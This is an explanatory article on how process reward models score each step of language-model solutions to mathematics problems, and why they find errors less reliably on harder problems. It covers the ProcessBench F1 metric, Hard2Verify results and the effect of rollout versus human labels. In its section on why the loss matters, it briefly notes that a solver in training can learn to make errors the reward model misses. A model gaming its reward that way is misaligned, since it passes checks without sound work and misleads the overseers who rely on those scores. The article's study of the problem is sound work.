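# How process reward models lose accuracy at finding wrong steps outside their training domain

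## How a process reward model finds the first wrong step

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that learns to score each step of a worked solution rather than only its final answer. The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver, and each score estimates whether the reasoning is still sound at that step. A low score after a run of high ones therefore points to where the solution went wrong. Most PRMs learn from school and competition mathematics, and they find errors less reliably in harder problems, other subjects and the work of tool-using software agents.

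The main alternative to a process reward model (PRM) is the outcome reward model (ORM), which gives a whole solution a single score and learns from whether the final answer is right. These labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the answer with a reference, but a solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training on grade-school word problems. They found that in the best earlier system, 14.0% of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. Surprisingly, their own ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, though they noted that this might be a quirk of the dataset. On harder competition problems, Lightman, Kosaraju and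 colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a PRM picked out right solutions clearly more often than an ORM did.

### From step scores to a verdict

The input is a problem and a solution in numbered steps. Solvers tend to leave a blank line between steps, and most software cuts the text there. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe the standard machinery. The problem and the steps go into the model as one long text, with a separator after each step, and the model processes that text in a single pass from left to right. At every separator a small added layer converts the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. Nothing to the right of a separator can influence the number there, so the score for step *t* depends only on the problem *x* and on the steps up to and including *t*:

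$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_0, \dots, s_t)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Jia and colleagues have their model output the probability of an error. Most PRMs output the probability that all is well, so that a high score is good, and the scores below follow that habit.)

Finding the first wrong step from a list of scores requires a decision threshold, the score below which a step counts as wrong. The predicted first error is the earliest step that scores below the threshold. If no step does, the prediction is that every step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5, while other evaluations try several values on labelled solutions and keep the best.

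The usual test of this skill is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the first error. ProcessBench counts steps from 0 and gives a flawless solution the label −1. Other work numbers steps differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for instance, counts from 1 and gives a flawless solution of *T* steps the label *T* + 1, so "step 2" can refer to different steps in different papers.

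The ProcessBench case math-22 asks for the integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution. The steps below condense that solution up to the point that matters, and the scores are invented to show how the rule works.

| Step | What the step does | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalls that cosine repeats every 360° | 0.98 |
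| 1 | Subtracts 360° from 568°, so that cos 568° = cos 208° | 0.95 |
| 2 | Uses "cos θ = cos(180° − θ)" to get cos 208° = cos(−28°) | 0.21 |
| 3 | Uses the evenness of cosine to get cos(−28°) = cos 28° | 0.64 |

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. The identity in step 2 is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The solver needed cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into the correct answer, 152°. The solver gets 28° instead, but cos 28° is about 0.88, while cos 568° is about −0.88.

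The same scores can give a right or wrong verdict depending on the threshold. At 0.5, step 2 is the first step that scores too low, which matches the experts' label. At 0.2, no step scores below the threshold, so the rule misses the error and accepts the solution as correct. At 0.96, the rule stops at step 1, which is correct, and raises a false alarm even though step 2 has by far the lowest score in the table.

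### Why only the first error counts

Step 3 could be called correct or incorrect. It properly applies the fact that cosine is an even function, but to an expression that should never have appeared. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic, in which a step computes *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number. ProcessBench avoids this ambiguity by not scoring anything after the first error.

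Jia and colleagues label the whole beginning of a solution, from the problem up to step *t*, rather than step *t* alone. Once a beginning contains an error, every longer one does too, so the label can change from right to wrong but never back. The first wrong step is the one where the label changes. A real PRM's scores don't have to follow this pattern (in the table they fall to 0.21 and rise again to 0.64), but the decision rule still stops at the first low score.

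Training data largely follow the same convention, though projects handle the steps after the first error differently. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first wrong step, and in most of their data collection the labellers stopped there. One reason was the amount of labelling work. Without an answer that is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct takes the same work as finding its first mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleted all later steps from their training data to avoid confusing the model. Uesato and colleagues kept them and labelled them all incorrect. A few projects judge later steps individually, including *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark that requires a judgement of every step.

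The location of the first wrong step also depends on how the grader defines an error. According to *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), earlier work relied on an informal understanding of step correctness and never defined it. The ProcessBench guidelines count miscalculations, invalid deductions and misapplied concepts as errors, but count a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which takes its labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. A model trained on such labels should therefore flag some solutions too early by ProcessBench's standard. This does seem to happen, as the number of flags before the reference step rose from 158 to 379 between 532 and 1,332 training updates. *LeanPRM* attributes most of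 its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in definition, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the explanation directly.

### Error accuracy, correct-solution accuracy and F1

ProcessBench reports two accuracies. Error accuracy, *a*, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the first wrong step. A near miss earns nothing: on math-22, "step 3" is as bad an answer as "all correct". Correct-solution accuracy, *b*, is the share of flawless solutions in which the model flags no step at all. The headline figure is the harmonic mean of the two,

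$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Readers who know F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall should note that *a* and *b* are neither of those.

An ordinary average would flatter the wrong models. Take Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general solver of mathematics problems that Zheng and colleagues prompted to look for errors. On the part of the benchmark that comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, it passed all 193 flawless solutions, so *b* was 100%. Of the 207 flawed ones it located the error in 15.5%, or 32 solutions. The average of the two accuracies is about 58%, and the plain share of right verdicts over all 400 solutions is about 56%. Either figure suggests a mediocre error-finder, when in fact this model let nearly every error through or put it in the wrong place. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients:

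$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 15.5 \times 100}{15.5 + 100} \approx 26.8$$

A program that always printed "all correct" would get 48% of these verdicts right but score an F1 of 0. A model that rejects too many correct solutions also scores low. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the solver from the cosine example, located 40.6% of the errors in the same set but passed only 4.7% of the correct solutions, so its F1 was only 8.4.

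On a flawed solution, a PRM can flag an error too early, too late, or not at all. F1 doesn't distinguish between these mistakes because error accuracy counts them all the same, but the difference matters for some purposes. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a solver for the steps before the PRM's first flag. Under this method, an early flag does little more than withhold reward for some correct steps, while a late flag rewards wrong ones.

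### Judges, training labels and shifts

A prompted judge, which many papers call a critic model, can also find the first wrong step, and it needs no special training. It is a general language model that receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to return the number of the first wrong step. It can reason at length before it answers. On math-22, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tried the suspect identity with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and returned 2. The PRM described above uses much less computation because it scores the steps in a single pass, but it gives no reasons for its scores. Some newer designs combine features of both. The generative PRMs in Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write a critique of each step before scoring it.

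PRMs also differ in where their training labels come from. A human step label is a person's judgement that a step is right or wrong. The best-known collection of these labels is PRM800K, by Lightman and colleagues. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers could also mark an ambiguous step as neutral.

Because such work is expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the person with a calculation. A language model takes the solution as far as a given step and finishes it *N* times. If $a_j$ is the final answer of the *j*-th attempt and $a^*$ the right answer, the step receives either a soft or a hard label:

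$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rollout-estimated labels can be soft or hard. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight attempts continue from step 2 of math-22, and two of them correct the slip and reach 152. The soft label is then 0.25 and the hard label is 1, or "correct", even though the step is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rollout measures the chance of success from a step onward, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge the step itself.

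"Outside the training domain" covers two situations. A difficulty shift is a move to harder problems in the same subject, as when a PRM trained on GSM8K and MATH has to check solutions to Olympiad problems. A domain shift is a move to another subject or kind of task, such as chemistry questions or the records of an agent that calls tools and reads the results, as in *AgentProcessBench* (2026). A difficulty shift makes the model's task harder but hardly changes what "wrong step" means. A domain shift may change the meaning as well, since a pointless web search is not false in the way that an equation can be.

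The loss of accuracy matters because people use PRM scores to check solutions, to choose among many solutions to the same problem, and to reward other models during training. To choose among solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together and Wang and colleagues took the lowest one, so with either method a single misjudged step can cause a good solution to be rejected. In training, a solver can learn to make errors that the PRM misses. In mathematics, checking the final answer is a partial safeguard, but Lightman and colleagues expected that more complex domains would often lack an answer that is easy to check. A reliable judge of steps would be most useful in those domains, but most PRMs have had little or no training in them.

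## Accuracy on harder mathematics problems

ProcessBench takes its solutions from four collections of rising difficulty, which makes the effect of a difficulty shift easy to measure. Every PRM in its first evaluation scored lower on the two hard collections than on the two easier ones, and several lost more than half of their F1. It is less clear how much of this loss comes from difficulty, because the hard collections also differ in other ways.

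### The construction of ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two collections of mostly Olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The benchmark has 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other three sets, and half the solutions in each set reach the right answer.

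Some solvers leave a blank line after every equation and others rarely do, so the raw steps varied widely in size. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical boundaries. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed during this reformatting.

Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth annotator joined them until three had named the same step. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. The annotators were given reference solutions because even they hesitated on Olympiad problems when they weren't sure of the right approach.

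On hard problems, a right final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. Among solutions with a right final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### The first results

The scores below date from late 2024. The first three rows are PRMs. The Math-Shepherd model was trained on labels estimated from rollouts, Skywork-PRM-7B is an open model from Skywork, and Zheng and colleagues trained the third on PRM800K's human step labels. The other three rows are prompted judges: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and reasoning model o1-mini.

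| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | F1 points lost, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 25.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 10.8 |

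Skywork-PRM-7B declines more than prompted judges as problems get harder, but Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs in general do so doesn't hold. The PRM800K model lost slightly fewer points than GPT-4o and far fewer than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Math-Shepherd also lost only 24 points, though this was half of its low starting score.

Most of Skywork-PRM-7B's loss of accuracy came between MATH and OlympiadBench, where its F1 fell by 30.7 points. The model trained on PRM800K lost 11.9 points between the same benchmarks, and o1-mini lost 1.7. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. Unfamiliar problems do not always lower accuracy, however. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, yet the model trained on it scored higher on GSM8K, which is easier, than on MATH.

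### Missed errors and false alarms

The two accuracies behind F1 don't fall together in every model.

| Model | Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | error | 61.8 | 43.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 |
| | correct-solution | 82.9 | 69.2 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | error | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| | correct-solution | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
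| GPT-4o | error | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| | correct-solution | 91.2 | 76.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| o1-mini | error | 88.9 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| | correct-solution | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

The PRM800K model mainly gets worse at locating errors. On Omni-MATH, it still passes 208 of the 241 error-free solutions, but it finds the first wrong step in only about 226 of the 759 flawed ones. Skywork-PRM-7B gets worse at both tasks. It finds the first wrong step in about 106 of the flawed solutions and passes only 101 of the error-free ones.

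The F1 score barely reflects this second failure. If Skywork-PRM-7B had kept its GSM8K correct-solution accuracy of 82.9% on Omni-MATH, its F1 there would have been 24.0 instead of 21.0. The 41-point drop in correct-solution accuracy lowered F1 by only 3 points, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the model to filter solutions.

False alarms probably lower error accuracy too, because first errors tend to come later in harder problems, leaving more correct steps that a model can wrongly flag first. Many first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 on the two Olympiad collections. A model that flags a step in 58% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions will presumably also flag a correct early step in many flawed ones. The published scores don't show the size of this effect. The PRM800K model raises few false alarms, so its failures are more likely to be missed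 errors.

Zheng and colleagues set the decision threshold for the Skywork models on GSM8K, which could explain a small part of the models' low scores on Omni-MATH. Choosing the best threshold for Omni-MATH separately raises the F1 of Skywork-PRM-7B only from 21.0 to 23.1.

### What else changes with difficulty

The simplest explanation for these results is that harder mathematics is harder to check, but the four collections also differ in other ways, each of which could lower the scores on its own. The last row of the table is calculated from the counts that Zheng and colleagues report.

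| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, flawed solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Average steps, flawless solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Flawed solutions with 10 or more steps | 3.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% | 29.2% |
| First three annotators agree, flawed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agree, flawless | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
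| Flawed solutions with a right final answer | 3% | 16% | 24% | 34% |

Every extra step in a solution is another chance of a false alarm. Comparing the two Olympiad collections gives a rough check on whether length drives false alarms. Omni-MATH seems to be the harder of the two, judging by annotator agreement and by the share of right answers that rest on wrong steps, but the error-free solutions in OlympiadBench are longer. Models prone to false alarms reject more error-free solutions on OlympiadBench, as we would expect if length were the cause. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 31.9% of them there and 41.9% on Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o accepts 58.4% and 65.6%. Error accuracy is slightly lower on Omni-MATH for both models, so length seems to explain the false alarms better than the missed errors.

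The models that wrote the solutions also differ between the problem sets. Zheng and colleagues left four of the weaker models out of the Olympiad collections because those models solved too few of the problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 69 of the 207 flawed solutions in GSM8K and none of those in Omni-MATH. If small models make more obvious mistakes, GSM8K is easier to check partly because small models wrote more of its flawed solutions.

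The labels also become less certain on harder problems. The first three annotators all agreed on two thirds of the flawed GSM8K solutions but on fewer than half of those from Omni-MATH, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some Olympiad labels may be wrong. A model that finds the true error in a mislabeled solution gets no credit, which can make the measured loss of accuracy too large. But the benchmark also discards solutions on which annotators could not agree. If these came mostly from the hardest problems, the benchmark lacks the cases on which PRMs would do worst, and the real loss is larger than the measured one.

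Finally, a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions reach the right answer. A prompted judge is given the whole solution, so the right answer may make it more likely to miss the mistake. A standard PRM scores early steps without access to the answer, so the answer can't bias those scores. But a mistake that doesn't change the answer, such as a missing case, may also be harder for either model to detect.

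The o1-mini results limit how much these factors can explain. Zheng and colleagues tested that model on the same long solutions by the same solvers and graded it against the same labels. It still picked the same step as the experts in 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so wrong labels probably account for failures on at most about a quarter of them. The PRM800K model failed on 70% and Skywork-PRM-7B on 86%. The comparison with o1-mini doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length or the choice of solver, since either could hurt a weak model more than a strong one. Separating them would require comparing equally long solutions, by the same solver, to easy and hard problems, but ProcessBench reports scores only by collection.

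How much accuracy a model loses on harder problems also depends heavily on its training, even when the test and the base model stay the same. Zhang and colleagues started from the same Qwen model that underlies the PRM800K model and trained it on rollout-estimated labels, which reflect how likely a step is to lead to the right answer more than whether the step itself is correct. Their model scored higher than the PRM800K model, which was trained on human labels, on GSM8K (77.0 against 68.2) but much lower on Omni-MATH (20.2 against 44.3).

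### Later process reward models

PRMs have improved a good deal since those first results, and the gap between easy and hard problems has narrowed.

| PRM | Year | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | F1 change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | −16.2 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 2025 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 59.7 | −18.2 |
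| RSP (4B) | 2026 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 60.9 | 57.1 | −16.4 |
| TCRM-Llama3.1-8B | 2026 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | −40.6 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | +0.6 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models come from Zhang and colleagues, and their scores here come from the leaderboard in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The larger model has about ten times as many parameters as the smaller one and scores 3 to 7 points higher on every collection, but its score drops just as much from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

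The MATH scores are harder to compare. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which introduced the model RSP, includes a rerun of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The rerun scored within a point of the figures above on three collections, but on MATH it scored 67.3 instead of 77.6. RSP's apparent lead on MATH depends on the lower figure. Training and test problems can also overlap, because PRM800K's training set contains 4,500 problems from the original MATH test set, which ProcessBench draws on too. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own PRM. If a later project didn't, its MATH score may be too high, which would make the drop from MATH to OlympiadBench look steeper than it should.

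Much of the recent progress has been on harder problems. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained PathFinder-PRM to check each step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies before scoring it. A version trained only on PRM800K beat the earlier PRM800K model by 5.9 points on GSM8K and by 12.3 on Omni-MATH. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a PRM that needed no step labels, and its clearest improvement over a prompted judge was a 15-point gain in error accuracy on Omni-MATH. Some recent models still lose accuracy on harder problems, however. The F1 of TCRM-Llama3.1-8B, which learned from outcome labels, falls by more than half.

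The RSP experiments also reproduced the original finding with a different base model. A plain PRM built on Qwen3-4B and trained on a fifth of PRM800K fell from 69.8 on GSM8K to 47.9 on Omni-MATH. The 2024 model, which was larger and had much more of the data available for training, had similar scores of 68.2 and 44.3.

GPRM-14B seems to have escaped the loss altogether. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a generative PRM that sees the entire solution, including the steps after the one it is judging, along with its own verdicts on the earlier steps. It writes an analysis before each verdict. Its F1 is almost the same on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, but the two accuracies behind that figure move in opposite directions:

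| GPRM-14B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error accuracy | 62.3 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Correct-solution accuracy | 93.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 78.3 |

As the problems get harder, GPRM-14B locates more of the errors but also rejects more correct solutions. The share of correct solutions with a false alarm rises from about 7% to about 22%, but F1 stays flat because the two changes offset each other. F1 also stays flat partly because it starts low. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, GPRM-14B fails to locate the error in more than a third of the flawed solutions, and its F1 is nearly 8 points below that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This may be because its training drew hard cases from PRM800K, which has no grade-school problems.

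Seeing the later steps probably isn't what keeps GPRM's scores from falling much on harder problems. GenPRM-7B, an earlier generative PRM that doesn't see later steps, scores 73.7 on GSM8K and 73.8 on Omni-MATH in the same comparison. Written reasoning isn't enough to prevent a drop, since R-PRM-7B also reasons in writing and falls from 80.7 to 60.1. These figures call for a little caution, because Zhang, Jiao and colleagues miscopied some results of older models (Skywork-PRM-7B's correct-solution accuracy on MATH appears as 62.2% instead of 69.2%). The rows for GPRM-14B are at least consistent with their F1 scores. If they are right, GPRM-14B's 75.3 is the best Omni-MATH score of the PRMs discussed here, but it is still 7 points below o1-mini's score from 2024.

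### Proofs of recent Olympiad problems

ProcessBench consists mainly of problems with a short final answer, and none of the models that wrote its solutions was among the strongest even in 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 competition problems published in 2024 or later, nearly half of them from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems are open-ended, and these usually require a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models of 2025, wrote the solutions.

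The benchmark has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. A first annotator graded every step, and reviewers then checked the grades in three rounds. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution, and each review took about an hour. The percentages in the results imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 PRMs and prompted judges. On first-error localisation, with the same F1 as in ProcessBench, most of them did badly.

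| Model | ProcessBench F1 (average) | Hard2Verify F1 | Error accuracy | Correct-solution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 25.6 | 44.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 62.7 | 78.6 |

The strongest PRM scores 37.3 on Hard2Verify, down from 78.3, but the higher figure is an average that includes grade-school problems. Its score on Omni-MATH alone is 71.1, so the drop from Omni-MATH to Hard2Verify is 34 points, still twice the drop from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

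Pandit and colleagues observe that weak judges fail by passing nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a clear example, but the PRMs fail differently. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passes only 22% of the flawed solutions as correct. Its first flag falls on the right step in 28% of them and in the wrong place in 50%. Skywork-PRM-7B flags at least one step in 96% of the flawed solutions and 82% of the flawless ones, so its flags carry almost no information about whether a solution is flawed.

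The PRM results are probably based on few solutions. The accuracies of the Qwen PRMs are multiples of 1/82 and 1/18, which suggests that Pandit and colleagues scored these models on about 100 of the 200 solutions. A correct-solution accuracy of 55.6% would then mean 10 out of 18, and two more or fewer would change it by 11 points. The low error accuracy is based on more solutions, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

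Hard2Verify, like ProcessBench, doesn't isolate difficulty. It also sets a stricter standard than ProcessBench for a correct step. Annotators had to check that every theorem used was stated correctly and that its conditions held, and they marked steps with unfounded leaps as wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an identity at a single point but stated it as general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. A prompted judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, marked both steps correct. A PRM with little training on proofs may do the same, in which case part of its loss in accuracy comes from the change in what counts as an error.

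How easily mistakes are caught also depends on the strength of the solver. When the three solvers judged each other's work, all of them caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than those of the other two. This supports the suspicion that mistakes in ProcessBench's easy collections are easier to catch partly because small models wrote many of the flawed solutions.

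Harder problems may still reduce accuracy because the checking model knows too little to check them. Pandit and colleagues note that their ranking of prompted judges roughly follows the judges' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a model needs some minimum of that ability before it can check a solution. That minimum may be lower than the ability needed to solve the problem. When the three solvers graded their own solutions, on most problems they judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right.

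## How the source of training labels affects the loss

PRMs built on the same base model lose very different amounts of accuracy on harder problems, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't be the whole reason for the loss. Much of the difference comes from their training labels.

### Labelling a step by rollouts

Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. A model they call the completer writes *K* continuations of the solution from a given step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

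Math-Shepherd used *K* = 8 and an open mathematics model, LLemma-7B, as the completer. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The paper trained its PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, and acknowledged that its definition of a good step introduces some noise.

A small invented example shows where the noise comes from. A problem asks for the remainder of 7⁴ on division by 5. Since 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and 2⁴ = 16, the answer is 1. The solver's first step, however, claims that 7 leaves a remainder of 3. The completer continues from this false step eight times:

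| Continuations | What they do | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accept the remainder 3 and compute 3⁴ = 81 | 1 (right) |
| 1 | Notices the mistake and computes 2⁴ = 16 | 1 (right) |
| 2 | Accept the remainder 3 but miscalculate 3⁴ as 64 | 4 (wrong) |

The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so the false step counts as correct. Only one of the six successful continuations repaired the mistake. The other five got the right answer by luck, because 2⁴ and 3⁴ leave the same remainder. If the problem had asked for 7³, the right answer would have been 3, and a continuation that used the wrong remainder would have computed 27 and answered 2. If only the repairing continuation then succeeded, the hard label would still be 1, but the soft label would drop to 0.125 although the step is just as false.

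Rollouts can also make a correct step look wrong, if the completer can't finish the problem from there. Let *p* be the chance that a single continuation succeeds. The chance of a hard label of 1 is then

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *K* = 8, a wrong step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten is labeled "correct" 57% of the time. A correct step in a hard problem, from which the completer succeeds one time in twenty, is labeled "wrong" 66% of the time. A stronger completer mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones, because it also repairs more mistakes, and a weaker completer has the opposite effect.

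### Right answers that hide wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons why PRMs trained on such labels generalise badly. The labels depend heavily on the language model that generates the solutions, so they may carry little information about steps that other models write. Language models also often reach the right answer through a wrong step, which makes any label based on the answer less reliable. Zheng and colleagues offer both reasons as intuitive arguments and didn't test either one separately.

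Their annotations show that solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often on harder problems, from 3.5% of the time on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This trend held for every solver, and none had an unusually high rate of such errors. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend when people checked right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A wrong step in such a solution has already led to the right answer once, so there is a good chance that at least one of eight new continuations will also reach it, which would give the step a hard label of 1.

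These figures don't directly measure errors in the training labels. Math-Shepherd's training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, so the errors behind the 51.8% figure for Omni-MATH can't have corrupted its labels. Such errors could still matter at test time, because a PRM that has learned to predict success may not flag mistakes that don't prevent it.

If so, PRMs trained on rollout-estimated labels should be especially bad at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues to compare these PRMs' error accuracy on all flawed ProcessBench solutions and on the flawed ones that reach the right answer. It leaves out GSM8K, which has only seven such solutions.

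| PRM | Labels | MATH: all / right answer | OlympiadBench: all / right answer | Omni-MATH: all / right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollout | 18.0 / 12.8 | 15.0 / 13.7 | 14.2 / 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | rollout | 18.9 / 9.6 | 7.4 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 1.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollout | 21.7 / 13.8 | 8.2 / 7.5 | 9.6 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 48.0 / 50.0 | 35.7 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 28.2 |

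The prediction holds on MATH, where all three PRMs with rollout-estimated labels do worse at finding errors when the final answer is right, and the PRM with human labels doesn't. This comparison rests on only 94 solutions. On Omni-MATH, two of the three rollout-labeled PRMs show no such difference. They find so few errors of any kind there that errors hidden behind a right answer can't be their main problem.

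Zhang and colleagues found another sign that some PRMs base their scores mostly on the answer. When they scored sampled solutions with Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the final step, which usually contains the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of them.

### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues collected 860,000 solutions and labelled them twice. They made one set of labels from rollouts, with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as the completer, and the other by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, to check each solution step by step and stop at the first error. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and one each on the existing Math-Shepherd and PRM800K datasets. All four PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

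| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Points lost, GSM8K to Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 54.8 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Judge (new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 24.8 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 23.9 |

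Only the two PRMs trained on the new data allow a controlled comparison, because they share the same base model, problems and solutions. Replacing rollout labels with judge labels cut the loss by 29 points. Of these, 13 come from a lower score on GSM8K and 16 from a higher score on Omni-MATH, so judge labels did improve accuracy on hard problems.

On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted 54.4% of flawless solutions, compared with 95.4% for the PRM trained on judge labels. It also located fewer errors, 12.1% compared with 22.3%. We would expect this many false alarms if the completer had often failed after correct steps, because those labels would have trained the PRM to mark unfamiliar but sound reasoning as wrong.

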